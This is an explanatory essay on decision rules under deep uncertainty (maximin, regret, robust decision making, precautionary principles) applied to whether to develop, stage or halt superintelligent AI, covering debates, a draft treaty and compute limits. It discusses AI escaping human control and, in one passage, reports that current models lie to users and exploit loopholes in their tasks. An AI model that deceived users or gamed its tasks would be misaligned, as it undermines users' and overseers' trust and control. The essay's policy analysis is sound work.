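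Others objected that doubting one's model is not automatically reassuring. Suppose a pessimist's model gives a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, and the pessimist thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the model is sound. The overall probability of catastrophe then depends on what probability the pessimist would assign without the model. If that is 2 percent, the overall probability is 46 percent (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.02), and if it is 50 percent, the overall probability is 70 percent.

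Critics also complained that "nobody can know" is too easy to say. A physicist can show that nobody could take a single look at a pinball table and predict the ball's path beyond a certain number of bounces, and other physicists can check the argument. Yet a skilled player can keep the ball in play for a long time by watching it and reacting. People who call AI unpredictable seldom say how far ahead prediction becomes impossible, or whether that limit still applies to someone who can keep watching and intervening.

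### One table, several rules

Suppose a government has to choose between letting AI development run at full speed, allowing it in stages, and halting it. Suppose also that AI will turn out to be either benign or hazardous. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and other numbers would give other answers.

| Option | If AI is benign | If AI is hazardous | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
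|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | −1000 | −1000 | 1000 |
| Stages | 80 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If p is the probability that AI is hazardous, the expected values are 100 − 1100p for full speed, 80 − 140p for stages, and 0 for a halt. Full speed is best when p is below 2.1 percent, stages from there up to 57 percent, and a halt above that. Listeners who took the same warning to mean 10 or 50 percent would choose stages, and those who took it to mean 90 percent would choose a halt, so Ngo's claim that the difference rarely matters holds for two of the three estimates.

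The table also illustrates the worry about best guesses. At p = 2 percent, full speed has an expected value of 78 and stages 77.2. At 10 percent, full speed is worth −10 and stages 66. A government that chose full speed because its best guess was 2 percent would expect to do 0.8 points better than with stages if the guess was right, but 76 points worse if the figure should have been 10 percent.

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that option is the halt, because its worst outcome is 0, compared with −60 and −1000 for the others. The rule needs no probabilities because it depends only on worst outcomes, but this also means the result would be the same if the chance of a hazard were one in a billion, or if full speed were worth a million points in the benign case.

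Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. If AI is benign, full speed would have been best, so stages fall short by 20 and a halt by 100. If AI is hazardous, a halt would have been best, so stages fall short by 60 and full speed by 1000. Stages have the smallest maximum shortfall, 60, so minimax regret favors them. Unlike maximin, it counts lost benefits against an option.

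But minimax regret can change its answer when someone adds an option that nobody takes. Suppose an official proposes an emergency defence programme worth 100 if AI is hazardous, because it also blocks other threats, and −500 if AI is benign. The best choice in the hazardous case is now worth 100, so the regret for stages rises to 160. The halt's greatest regret is still 100, and the new programme's is 600. The rule now picks the halt, although the payoffs of stages and the halt have not changed.

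A compromise rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes, with the weight on the worst representing the decision-maker's pessimism. In this table no option does better in the hazardous case than in the benign one, so a pessimism of 30 percent gives the same scores as a 30 percent probability of hazard. Maximin is the same rule with pessimism at 100 percent, so here it ranks the options as though hazard were certain. Bayesians can fairly say that, at least in a table this simple, using these rules amounts to assigning hazard a probability.

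A halt looks safe in the table only because it brings no loss if AI is hazardous, and that assumes nobody else keeps building. Suppose instead that a less careful rival keeps building, so that a halt leads to an outcome of −600 if AI is hazardous. The worst outcomes are then −1000 for full speed, −60 for stages and −600 for a halt, so stages become the maximin choice. Stages now also beat a halt in both cases, so a halt is no longer best at any probability.

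This result depends on keeping the −60 for stages unchanged. A developer that moves in stages may also fall behind a reckless rival, and if that raised its loss to 700, maximin would again favor the halt. People who can't agree on probabilities could use maximin only if they agreed on each option's worst possible outcome, and with AI they often disagree about that too.

### When the probability is a range

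Suppose the payoffs are the original ones and the evidence supports only a range of 1 to 60 percent for the chance that AI is hazardous.

| Option | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 89 | −560 |
| Stages | 78.6 | −4 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

Full speed is best at the low end of the range, the halt is best at the high end, and stages are best over most of the middle. A permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the range, so it allows all three. A strict rule allows only an option that is best under every probability, so it allows none. Mogensen and Thorstad object that both rules give single members of the imaginary committee too much power, because one member can approve an option under the permissive rule, or block one under the strict rule, even if all the others disagree.

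A cautious alternative is to compare each option's lowest expected value across the range and choose the option with the highest. This rule picks the halt, which beats stages by 4 points at 60 percent, even though stages are ahead by nearly 79 at 1 percent. If the range ended at 55 percent, the lowest value for stages would be 3 and the rule would pick stages. The arbitrary ends of the range are therefore a practical problem, because nobody could credibly claim that the evidence supports an upper end of 60 percent but rules out 55.

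Martin Starr, an operations researcher, proposed in the 1960s measuring how much of the range favours each option. Stages are best over about 93 percent of the range from 1 to 60, the halt over 5 percent, and full speed over 2 percent. The rule clearly favours stages, and moving an end of the range by a few points hardly changes the result.

All these rules lead to the same choice if the range of probabilities is narrow enough. Stages are best at any probability between 5 and 50 percent, so people whose estimates of the danger differ tenfold could still agree on what to do. It is worth checking whether one option is best across the whole range before arguing about the right probability.

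### Testing plans against many futures

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making (RDM) around 2000. The method starts from a plan instead of a forecast, and Lempert (2019) writes in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that it aims to improve decisions, not predictions. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan under many sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, and then change the plan.

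*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked for a water agency in Southern California. In 2005 the agency had adopted a 25-year plan that relied on pumping much more groundwater and recycling much more waste water, but did not account for climate change. In 2007 its managers and RAND's analysts began by agreeing on the goals, the choices and the main unknowns, such as future rainfall and the price of imported water. The analysts then tested the plan under 200 combinations of assumptions. It failed in about 120 of them, meaning that its total cost was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate.

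Next they searched the results for what the failures had in common. Costs were high when rainfall fell by at least 10 percent, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any of these three conditions was missing, the plan generally did reasonably well.

Knowing this, the managers could look for a better plan. The analysts tried one that kept the same early investments but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap passed a set limit. Failures dropped to about 30. More recycling and more storage of water from wet years reduced them to 25, and the agency chose this version. Lempert and colleagues report that the plan won support even from local people who doubted climate change, because nobody had to accept a climate forecast to see where the old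 plan was weak.

RDM can also show that a conclusion depends on a single assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover from 0 to 100 percent, along with 16 other quantities, and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money under most assumptions. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any assumption other than zero compensation would have reversed the agencies' conclusion.

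We can try a small version of the method on the AI table. The −60 for stages assumes that early releases always reveal a hazard before it does great harm. Suppose that they sometimes miss it, and that a missed hazard costs as much as it would at full speed. The option with the highest expected value is then:

| Chance that AI is hazardous | Stages always catch a hazard | Stages catch it 90% of the time | Stages catch it 50% of the time |
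|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Full speed | Full speed | Full speed |
| 5% | Stages | Stages | Stages |
| 20% | Stages | Stages | Halt |
| 40% | Stages | Halt | Halt |
| 60% | Halt | Halt | Halt |

At a 5 percent chance of hazard, stages are worthwhile even if they miss half of all hazards, but at 40 percent, a halt is better even if they miss only one in ten. An analyst would then ask the people designing the stages how to catch more hazards, and rerun the test with the new design.

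This is hard to do properly for AI because there is no model to run. The water agency's analysts could calculate what less rain would do to an aquifer, but nobody can calculate how a licensing law would change the chance that an AI system escapes control. People disagree about the very relationships that such a model would need. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls for policies that hold up across several plausible AI futures, since there is no agreed path for AI up to 2030. People can pursue that aim with a few written scenarios, but Lempert and colleagues warn that a small set can look arbitrary or biased. A policy that does well in four scenarios may do so because of who chose them.

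### The case for settling for "good enough"

RDM leaves the final choice to the decision-makers, but its developers tend to recommend a rule called robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes this as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that produces such an outcome under the widest set of circumstances. The rule resembles Starr's, except that an option gets credit wherever it is acceptable, not only where it is best.

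Mogensen and Thorstad defend this difference by comparing the rules to voting systems, with each probability in the range treated as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter chooses one favourite option, as in most elections. Under robust satisficing, each votes for every option they find acceptable, which is called approval voting. Mogensen and Thorstad imagine an electorate in which 60 percent prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy and 40 percent prefer the tax alone, so the combination wins. If the ballot instead lists two versions of the combination, with larger and smaller subsidies, its supporters may split 30–30 and the tax wins. Under approval voting, most of them would vote for both versions, and one of the combinations would still win.

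Vote-splitting matters for policy because people can divide an option into as many versions as they like. "Stages" could mean three stages or ten, with or without outside inspectors. It would be odd if listing these versions separately made a halt more attractive.

The defence works only if "good enough" means the same thing whatever other options are on the list. RAND's analysts have usually defined it as low regret, and adding an option can change the regret of every other option, as the emergency defence programme did. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold. They add that regret is a strange measure of catastrophe. If an unstoppable runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the Earth uninhabitable, every option would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

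Someone has to choose the fixed threshold, though. In the AI table, with a range of 1 to 60 percent, if the threshold is an expected value of at least 0, the halt passes at every probability in the range and stages pass over about 95 percent of it, so the halt ranks first. If the threshold is 10, the halt never passes, while stages pass over about 83 percent of the range. A cautious official and an ambitious one could each get the answer they wanted by choosing the threshold, and the rule provides no way to tell which choice is correct.

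A deeper objection is that robust satisficing may rely on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. To say that an option is acceptable over "most" of a range, one has to measure the range, and the obvious way is to weight every part equally. Equal weights on every value from 1 to 60 percent give an average of 30.5 percent, which looks very much like a best guess. Anyone willing to use those weights could have maximised expected value at 30.5 percent, and would also have chosen stages.

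Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that the weights would be probabilities only if exactly one number in the range were correct and we didn't know which. If the evidence supports nothing more precise than the range, no number in it is correct, so a measure of how much of the range favours an option is not a probability. They are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because RDM's developers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct probability exists.

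The reply also fails when analysts count futures instead of using probabilities, since exactly one future will happen. In the grid for stages, stages are best in 6 of 15 cells, but adding a row for a 10 percent chance of hazard, where they are best in all three columns, would raise this to 9 of 18. The count depends partly on which rows the analyst included, so the grid is better evidence of where stages fail than of how often they would.

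No one can tell from experience whether robust satisficing leads to better long-term policy, because the long-term results haven't happened yet. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that approval voting may be worse than some other voting system that needs no threshold. They consider this the strongest obstacle to their defence.

### When nobody can list the outcomes

Every rule so far needs a list of possible outcomes or a way of generating one. The philosopher Hilary Greaves asks how anyone can compare actions when most of their consequences are unforeseeable. In an example from her paper *Cluelessness*, she stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. One of those children may have a descendant who becomes a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century.

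Greaves argues that such effects don't fade, because each new person goes on to affect others, and that they don't reliably cancel out. If an action has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of n. With 10,000 effects it is around 100 units, far more than the value of one safe crossing.

Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless for decisions. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. The two should get equal credence, so they don't change the difference in expected value between helping and walking past, and the person deciding can rely on the effects she foresees.

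She is more troubled by what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are real but conflicting reasons to expect large unforeseen effects and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and reasonable people disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad in the long run. Those arguments aren't symmetrical, so we have no grounds to assume they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

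DiGiovanni's example of a pause in AI development fits Greaves's description of complex cluelessness, because the arguments for and against a pause are specific and rest on different evidence. A pause might give researchers time to make AI safe and governments time to prepare. It might also come too early, when AI systems are still too different from the dangerous ones for the research to be useful. Or it might bind only the careful developers while the careless ones catch up.

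A Bayesian would say we should each weigh the arguments as well as we can, form a credence, and act on it. Greaves grants that this may turn out to be right. She explores imprecise credences as an alternative, but they raise the same problem as probability ranges. If a pause looks better under some of the probabilities and worse under others, the permissive rule allows either choice.

DiGiovanni thinks the situation is worse, because nobody has thought of many of the possible consequences in any detail, a problem he calls unawareness. A person can't sensibly give a probability to an outcome that nobody has thought of, and a catch-all category for "everything else" has no obvious probability or value. He concludes that people who care impartially about all consequences, however distant, have no non-arbitrary reason to prefer one action to another. A slight advantage to one option wouldn't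 settle the choice for them, as it would if they were indifferent. He suggests that they choose on other grounds, such as a duty to stop present atrocities, or spend more time working out how to make such decisions.

One of DiGiovanni's critics replied that his argument would also rule out eating a sandwich, since nobody can list all the ways a sandwich might cause disaster. DiGiovanni answered that people understand how sandwiches work and have eaten many safely. The critic objected that nobody has eaten this particular sandwich, so even here one has to assume that past cases are relevant. That is true, but people have tested that assumption about sandwiches billions of times, while for smarter-than-human AI they have only loose comparisons like the inventions and the hominids.

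The same critic argued that forecasting gets harder gradually. Political forecasters also face events that nobody has thought of, and their forecasts still beat chance. He said it would be absurd to doubt their forecasts for 2027 merely because nobody has checked them yet. But forecasters have repeatedly checked one-year predictions against the results, and nobody has ever done this for predictions of a policy's effects a thousand years ahead. The critic may be right that there is no sharp line between one year and a thousand, but the evidence of skill could still run out somewhere in between.

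He also defended the assumption that unknown effects cancel out in expectation. If a stranger puts two hidden piles of weights on a scale and you know nothing about either, it seems reasonable to expect neither side to sink. DiGiovanni would accept this where there is real symmetry, as with the old lady. But he objects that people know a few relevant things about AI policies, and that these point in different directions with no sign that they balance exactly.

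Suppose the original AI table had another column, with a probability of 20 percent, for outcomes that nobody has thought of, and that AI has a 10 percent chance of being hazardous if one of the listed outcomes occurs. The listed outcomes then put stages ahead of a halt by 52.8 points (0.8 × 66). A halt would come out ahead overall only if it beat stages by more than 264 points on average in the unlisted outcomes. A government that answers for the next thirty years might reasonably doubt that the gap is so large, since most of what it cares about would happen in conditions it partly understands. Someone who counts every future generation equally has much less reason to doubt it, because the unlisted outcomes could include the whole later history of civilisation.

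Robust options may also hold up better against surprises. Mogensen and Thorstad mention, without endorsing it, the argument that a plan that does acceptably in every future people have thought of is more likely to avoid catastrophe in the ones they haven't. This is plausible when the surprises resemble the futures already considered. A water plan that copes with 200 kinds of drought in tests will probably cope with one more, but those tests provide little evidence of how it would do in an earthquake.

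## Should the default be to go ahead or to hold back?

A default determines what happens while people are still arguing. A company can usually sell a new kitchen gadget until someone shows that it is dangerous, but it can't sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug is safe enough. Smarter-than-human AI has no agreed default. Among people who accept that nobody can foresee its effects, some conclude that the default should be to go ahead and others that it should be to hold back.

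### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

*There Is No Turning Back on AI*, a reprint of the 2023 Cowen essay that Alexander attacked, starts from the printing press. Cowen writes that nobody who saw the first presses had any real idea of the changes they would bring, and neither did anyone at the start of the fossil fuel era. The press helped make the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and perhaps contributed to Europe's wars of religion. Cowen thinks anyone who could rerun history would still choose to have the press.

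Cowen concludes that people can't predict even the medium-term effects of radical new technologies, and recommends "radical agnosticism", which means regarding every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He thinks thoughtful people end up frightened because it is easier to destroy than to create, so a story in which AI kills everyone is shorter and easier to imagine than one about how billions of people adapt. In his view, people become more pessimistic the longer they reason in the abstract, and the detail gives them an illusion of foresight. He therefore refuses to answer the pessimists step by step, though he supports practical work on making AI systems do what people want and has funded some of it.

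He then takes up the obvious objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. Americans have lived for decades with unusual safety and slow technological change, and he thinks this period is ending whatever they decide about AI. If they hold back, he argues, they will face upheaval anyway and may get nothing in return, or China may develop the technology first. He sees no prospect of international cooperation. He adds that Americans designed, or at least tolerated, a decentralised society so that they could take risks like this one.

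Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, also puts the burden of proof on people who are worried. He argues that they need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state to guard against a risk that is far from certain.

Several of Cowen's premises are forecasts. He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, and he expects states not to cooperate. He accepts that people can make imperfect short-term predictions, which might cover the second forecast, but the first is about the kind of long-run effect that he says nobody can foresee. He could defend it with the record of past inventions, but then he would have to show that those inventions are the right comparison for AI.

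History can also support a different policy. *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* accepts Cowen's call for historical reasoning but treats AGI as, in effect, the most powerful weapon ever made. It argues that a country must therefore stay ahead of its rivals and reliably control what it builds, and that developers are not on track to achieve that control. The essay recommends a crash programme of safety research and independent monitoring of AI companies, and rejects both a shutdown and going ahead unprepared.

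### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander accused Cowen of what he called the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will turn out fine. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he says he can't find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he replies to three possible readings.

One view is that disasters that kill everyone are so rare that we should assume a low probability until someone gives a strong argument for a higher one. Alexander challenges this view by asking the reader to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship, a hundred miles long, on its way to Earth. Nobody has been in that situation before, so there is no base rate, and few people would conclude that the ship was harmless.

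On another reading, extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. If only one of a hundred listed possibilities is fatal, the chance of death seems to be 1 percent, and adding another hundred harmless possibilities would lower it to half a percent. Alexander objects that this calculation works only if every possibility is equally specific and equally likely.

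His objection also weakens Cowen's remark that all specific scenarios are unlikely. Many different scenarios could end in extinction. If there were five unrelated ways for AI to kill everyone, each with a 4 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18 percent (1 − 0.96⁵). Many scenarios could also end well, so the fact that each one is unlikely doesn't favour either side.

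On the last reading, people should treat anything unproven as having no chance of being true. Alexander compares this with doctors' early reassurances that there was no evidence the coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't, either, and it turned out that it could.

All three replies are good, but Alexander's quotations skip the paragraphs in Cowen's essay about the plane and the end of the calm period, and none of his three readings covers them. That part of the argument requires only that holding back is also dangerous, or impossible, not that the risk from AI is low. The weak step is from "the calm is ending anyway" to "so we should go ahead with AI now". Someone who has to fly sooner or later still has good reason to inspect the plane first. And even if the calm is ending, not every kind of upheaval is equally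 bad, since a world without advanced AI might suffer wars and recessions that people would survive.

### Does total ignorance mean 50 percent?

Alexander's 50 percent rule for total uncertainty, which he illustrates with the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?", is a case of the principle of indifference. Under this principle, people give equal probability to each possibility when they have no reason to favour any of them. It works well for drawing a card from a shuffled pack, because everyone agrees that there are 52 possibilities.

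John Maynard Keynes explained the trouble with it in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Suppose you know nothing about the colour of a book. By Alexander's rule, there is a 50 percent chance that it is red, a 50 percent chance that it is black and a 50 percent chance that it is blue, which adds up to 150 percent. Keynes proposed using the principle only for possibilities that can't be split into further ones of the same kind. "Not red" fails this test because it splits into black, blue and so on.

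Keynes's fix doesn't produce a probability that AI will cause extinction. "AI does not cause extinction" includes prosperity, stagnation, dictatorship and much else, and "AI causes extinction" includes accidents, wars and deliberate attacks. Each of these can be divided again, and nobody can say where to stop.

The principle has similar trouble with quantities. Suppose all we know about some safety problem is that researchers will need between 10 and 30 years to solve it. If every number of years in that range is equally likely, the chance that they finish within 20 years is 50 percent. But we could express the same ignorance by saying that they will solve between a thirtieth and a tenth of the problem each year. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the chance that they finish within 20 years is 75 percent. We have no reason to prefer one description to the other.

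Alexander's rule shares this weakness with the list of alien motives, but that weakens his case less than it might seem. For real questions he recommends starting from base rates where they exist, and his own estimate of 33 percent came from thinking about AI, not from the rule. His objection to Cowen also holds without a number, because someone who claims to know nothing about how AI will turn out can't also claim to know that the danger is remote.

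### Ignorance is not evidence of doom either

Pessimists sometimes make the opposite mistake, again by relying on the principle of indifference. They treat all possible minds, or all possible ways to arrange matter, as equally likely, and argue that only a tiny fraction of them include anything people value. They conclude that if nobody knows where advanced AI will lead, it will almost certainly lead somewhere terrible.

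Developers don't pick minds at random, though. Nearly all possible arrangements of car parts don't work, yet factories routinely build working cars. A pessimist can answer that car makers understand how their parts fit together, while AI developers don't understand how training shapes a system's goals. That is a serious point, but it replaces the argument from ignorance with a claim about training that people can investigate.

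Scher, Abecassis and colleagues give a better version of the pessimists' case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They note that nobody can say with certainty why a modern AI system made a particular choice, or how it will act in situations unlike its training. On its own, this shows only that developers can't vouch for the system. They add evidence that today's models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. This evidence is relevant, though it comes from systems far weaker than those the researchers fear.

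Someone who really didn't know how AI would turn out would be less confident than both the optimists and the extreme pessimists. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can justify either deploying an advanced AI system or withholding it without understanding enough about it. But a company has to do one or the other, so somebody still needs a rule for choosing before anyone understands the system well enough.

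### What the precautionary principle asks for

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. Its best-known statement is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

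Philosophers usually call this a weak form, because it removes one excuse for inaction without prescribing any particular action. Extended to AI, it would rule out the excuse that nobody has proved superintelligence dangerous. But it wouldn't tell a government whether to ask companies for safety reports or to close their data centres, and people could still disagree about which measures are "cost-effective".

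Strong forms of the precautionary principle reverse the burden of proof. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners meeting at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin declared that people who propose a risky activity should have to make the case for its safety. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, describe an even stricter version, which prohibits any action that might endanger public health or safety unless its proposer can prove that it won't. They point out that every revolutionary technology carries some risk, so this rule would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future. They call it bad policy because regulation can do more harm than the risk it is meant to prevent.

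The European Union takes a middle position. Its version of the precautionary principle requires officials to weigh the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating, and Winter and Bullock say the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act relies on this version. They accept that it might fit with their own approach. But a precautionary principle that requires weighing the costs on both sides is close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis and needs much of the same missing information.

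### When should the worst case decide?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to find a form that is strong enough to guide decisions but doesn't forbid everything. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) he argued that maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, is reasonable under certain conditions, most of which he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
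- They care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

A hiker with a full lunchbox who finds an unfamiliar mushroom meets all four conditions. She doesn't know the odds that it is poisonous, she has little to gain from eating it, the worst outcome is death, and poisonous mushrooms exist. She should leave it alone. If she has no lunch and is starving, the case changes, because leaving the mushroom might also kill her.

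Extinction from AI clearly satisfies the condition about unacceptable outcomes, but people disagree about the other three. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. The first condition holds only for people who think such figures are worthless, because anyone who trusts them has a probability and doesn't need maximin.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence often argue, in effect, that the condition about gains holds, because narrower AI tools could provide most of what people want. A person with a fatal disease who believes that only superintelligence would find a cure in time would disagree, because she has a great deal to gain. Cowen would also disagree, because he thinks that holding back guarantees nothing worth having.

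The condition about realism is harder to apply than it looks. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if machines came to outperform people at every task. That suggests the fear has some basis, but a poll of opinions doesn't show how the disaster would happen. Calling a threat "realistic" also involves roughly judging its probability, which the decision-makers are supposed to be unable to do. A defender of Gardiner could reply that we can know how something could plausibly go wrong without knowing how likely it is, as the hiker knows how a poisonous mushroom would kill her.

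### Can a precaution forbid itself?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the best-known objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and related work. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against risky actions forbids every option. A government that blocks nuclear power stations to avoid accidents may end up burning more coal. Winter and Bullock estimate that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheaper nuclear power could have saved. Applied consistently, the strong principle would have prohibited both building the power stations and blocking them.

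Sunstein thinks that strong forms of the precautionary principle seem to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. People tend to fear new hazards more than familiar ones, and losses more than missed gains. He still accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes.

The objection applies to AI without much change. Building superintelligence might kill everyone, but refusing to build it might leave people without the means to stop a pandemic that kills everyone. A rule that bans any activity that could conceivably lead to extinction would ban both building it and refusing to build it.

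Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a usable version of the principle has to state how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it must be, before it calls for a precaution. He also requires the precaution to be proportional, which involves two tests. Consistency requires that the same version of the principle not also forbid the precaution. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

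Suppose the rule is to prevent anything that has a scientifically plausible way of causing human extinction. Someone who finds loss of control over AI plausible will conclude that the rule forbids superintelligence. Whether it also forbids a halt depends on what counts as plausible. If an imagined pandemic that only superintelligence could have stopped counts, the halt fails the consistency test. Under a stricter standard the halt might pass, but a sceptic could then say that loss of control doesn't meet that standard either. Steel's tests don't settle this dispute, but they require both sides to apply the same standard of evidence to the danger and to the remedy.

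### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technology, reverses the burden of proof in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on the statement on 22 October.

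The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The comparison with medicines partly supports him, since regulators keep every new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it works safely. But a drug company can test a drug on a few volunteers first. The Statement would prohibit development itself, so the evidence would have to come from theory and from weaker systems. Supporters would say that this is necessary if a failure in the first test could be irreversible. Critics could answer that scientists may never reach a consensus about such a machine without being allowed to build one.

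The condition about public support has little to do with uncertainty. Even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public could still refuse it. This condition is based on consent, so the precautionary principle can't justify it. Signatories who think people have a right to decide how their world changes may still find it the more important of the two conditions.

The press release also reports a national poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claims that 95 percent don't want a race to superintelligence. This figure seems to come from the poll's finding that only 5 percent support the present unregulated development. The other 95 percent could include people who have no opinion or want only mild rules, so the 64 percent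 figure is better evidence of support for the Statement.

The scope of the prohibition isn't entirely clear. The Statement's page describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release says "most". Since AI systems are much better at some tasks than others, a machine could meet the press release's definition years before it met the other.

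### A treaty that presumes danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, go much further. Their book's online supplement includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets out how governments could prevent anyone from building superintelligence. The drafters say they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

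The draft treaty's preamble expresses alarm at the prospect that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the uncertainty the draft deals with is mainly about timing. Article I bans activities that materially advance towards superintelligence "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Anyone who is as confident of the danger as the drafters, but doesn't know how close it is, has a reason to stop early. They don't need maximin to support the treaty, because ordinary expected value would recommend it too. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would be so dangerous will want a separate argument.

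The draft turns the presumption against developers in several ways:

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, unless a new international agency grants an exception |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | The agency must know beforehand and can refuse or pause the work |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free of oversight |
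| Unauthorised development above the limits | The parties assume that its aim is superintelligence |
| Selling AI chips to countries outside the treaty | Presumption of refusal |
| Running chips whose use inspectors can't verify | The owners must switch them off |

An operation is one basic calculation, such as a multiplication. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who propose a similar agreement with the same main limits, estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model. The ban would therefore stop companies from training new models on that scale, though they could keep using existing ones.

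People could still do small projects without permission. The draft exempts a group of AI chips from monitoring if it has no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and isn't linked into a larger group. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴. The draft makes approval the default in one case. If the agency doesn't respond to a report of medium-scale training within 30 days, the training may go ahead, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes.

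A precaution fails Steel's efficiency test if a less burdensome measure would protect people as well. Scher and colleagues argue that limits on training alone would not. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁴ operations would need about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, which is below the level that the agency would monitor. Both proposals therefore also restrict research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they list other drawbacks of a halt, including lost benefits, expense to industry and some risk of authoritarian abuse.

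The ban would be hard to end. The draft treaty has no time limit, and changing its purpose requires every party to agree, so a single government could keep the ban in force even after most scientists thought it unnecessary. A country could withdraw, but it would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that lifting the restrictions might be justified if there were a research field with years of success at solving problems of AI control, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong protection against misuse, and a development project under global monitoring.

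### Would other countries carry on?

Winter and Bullock object that restraint in liberal democracies might not reduce the overall risk, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. Scher and colleagues largely agree about one country acting alone. They estimate that a pause by the United States would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to be global.

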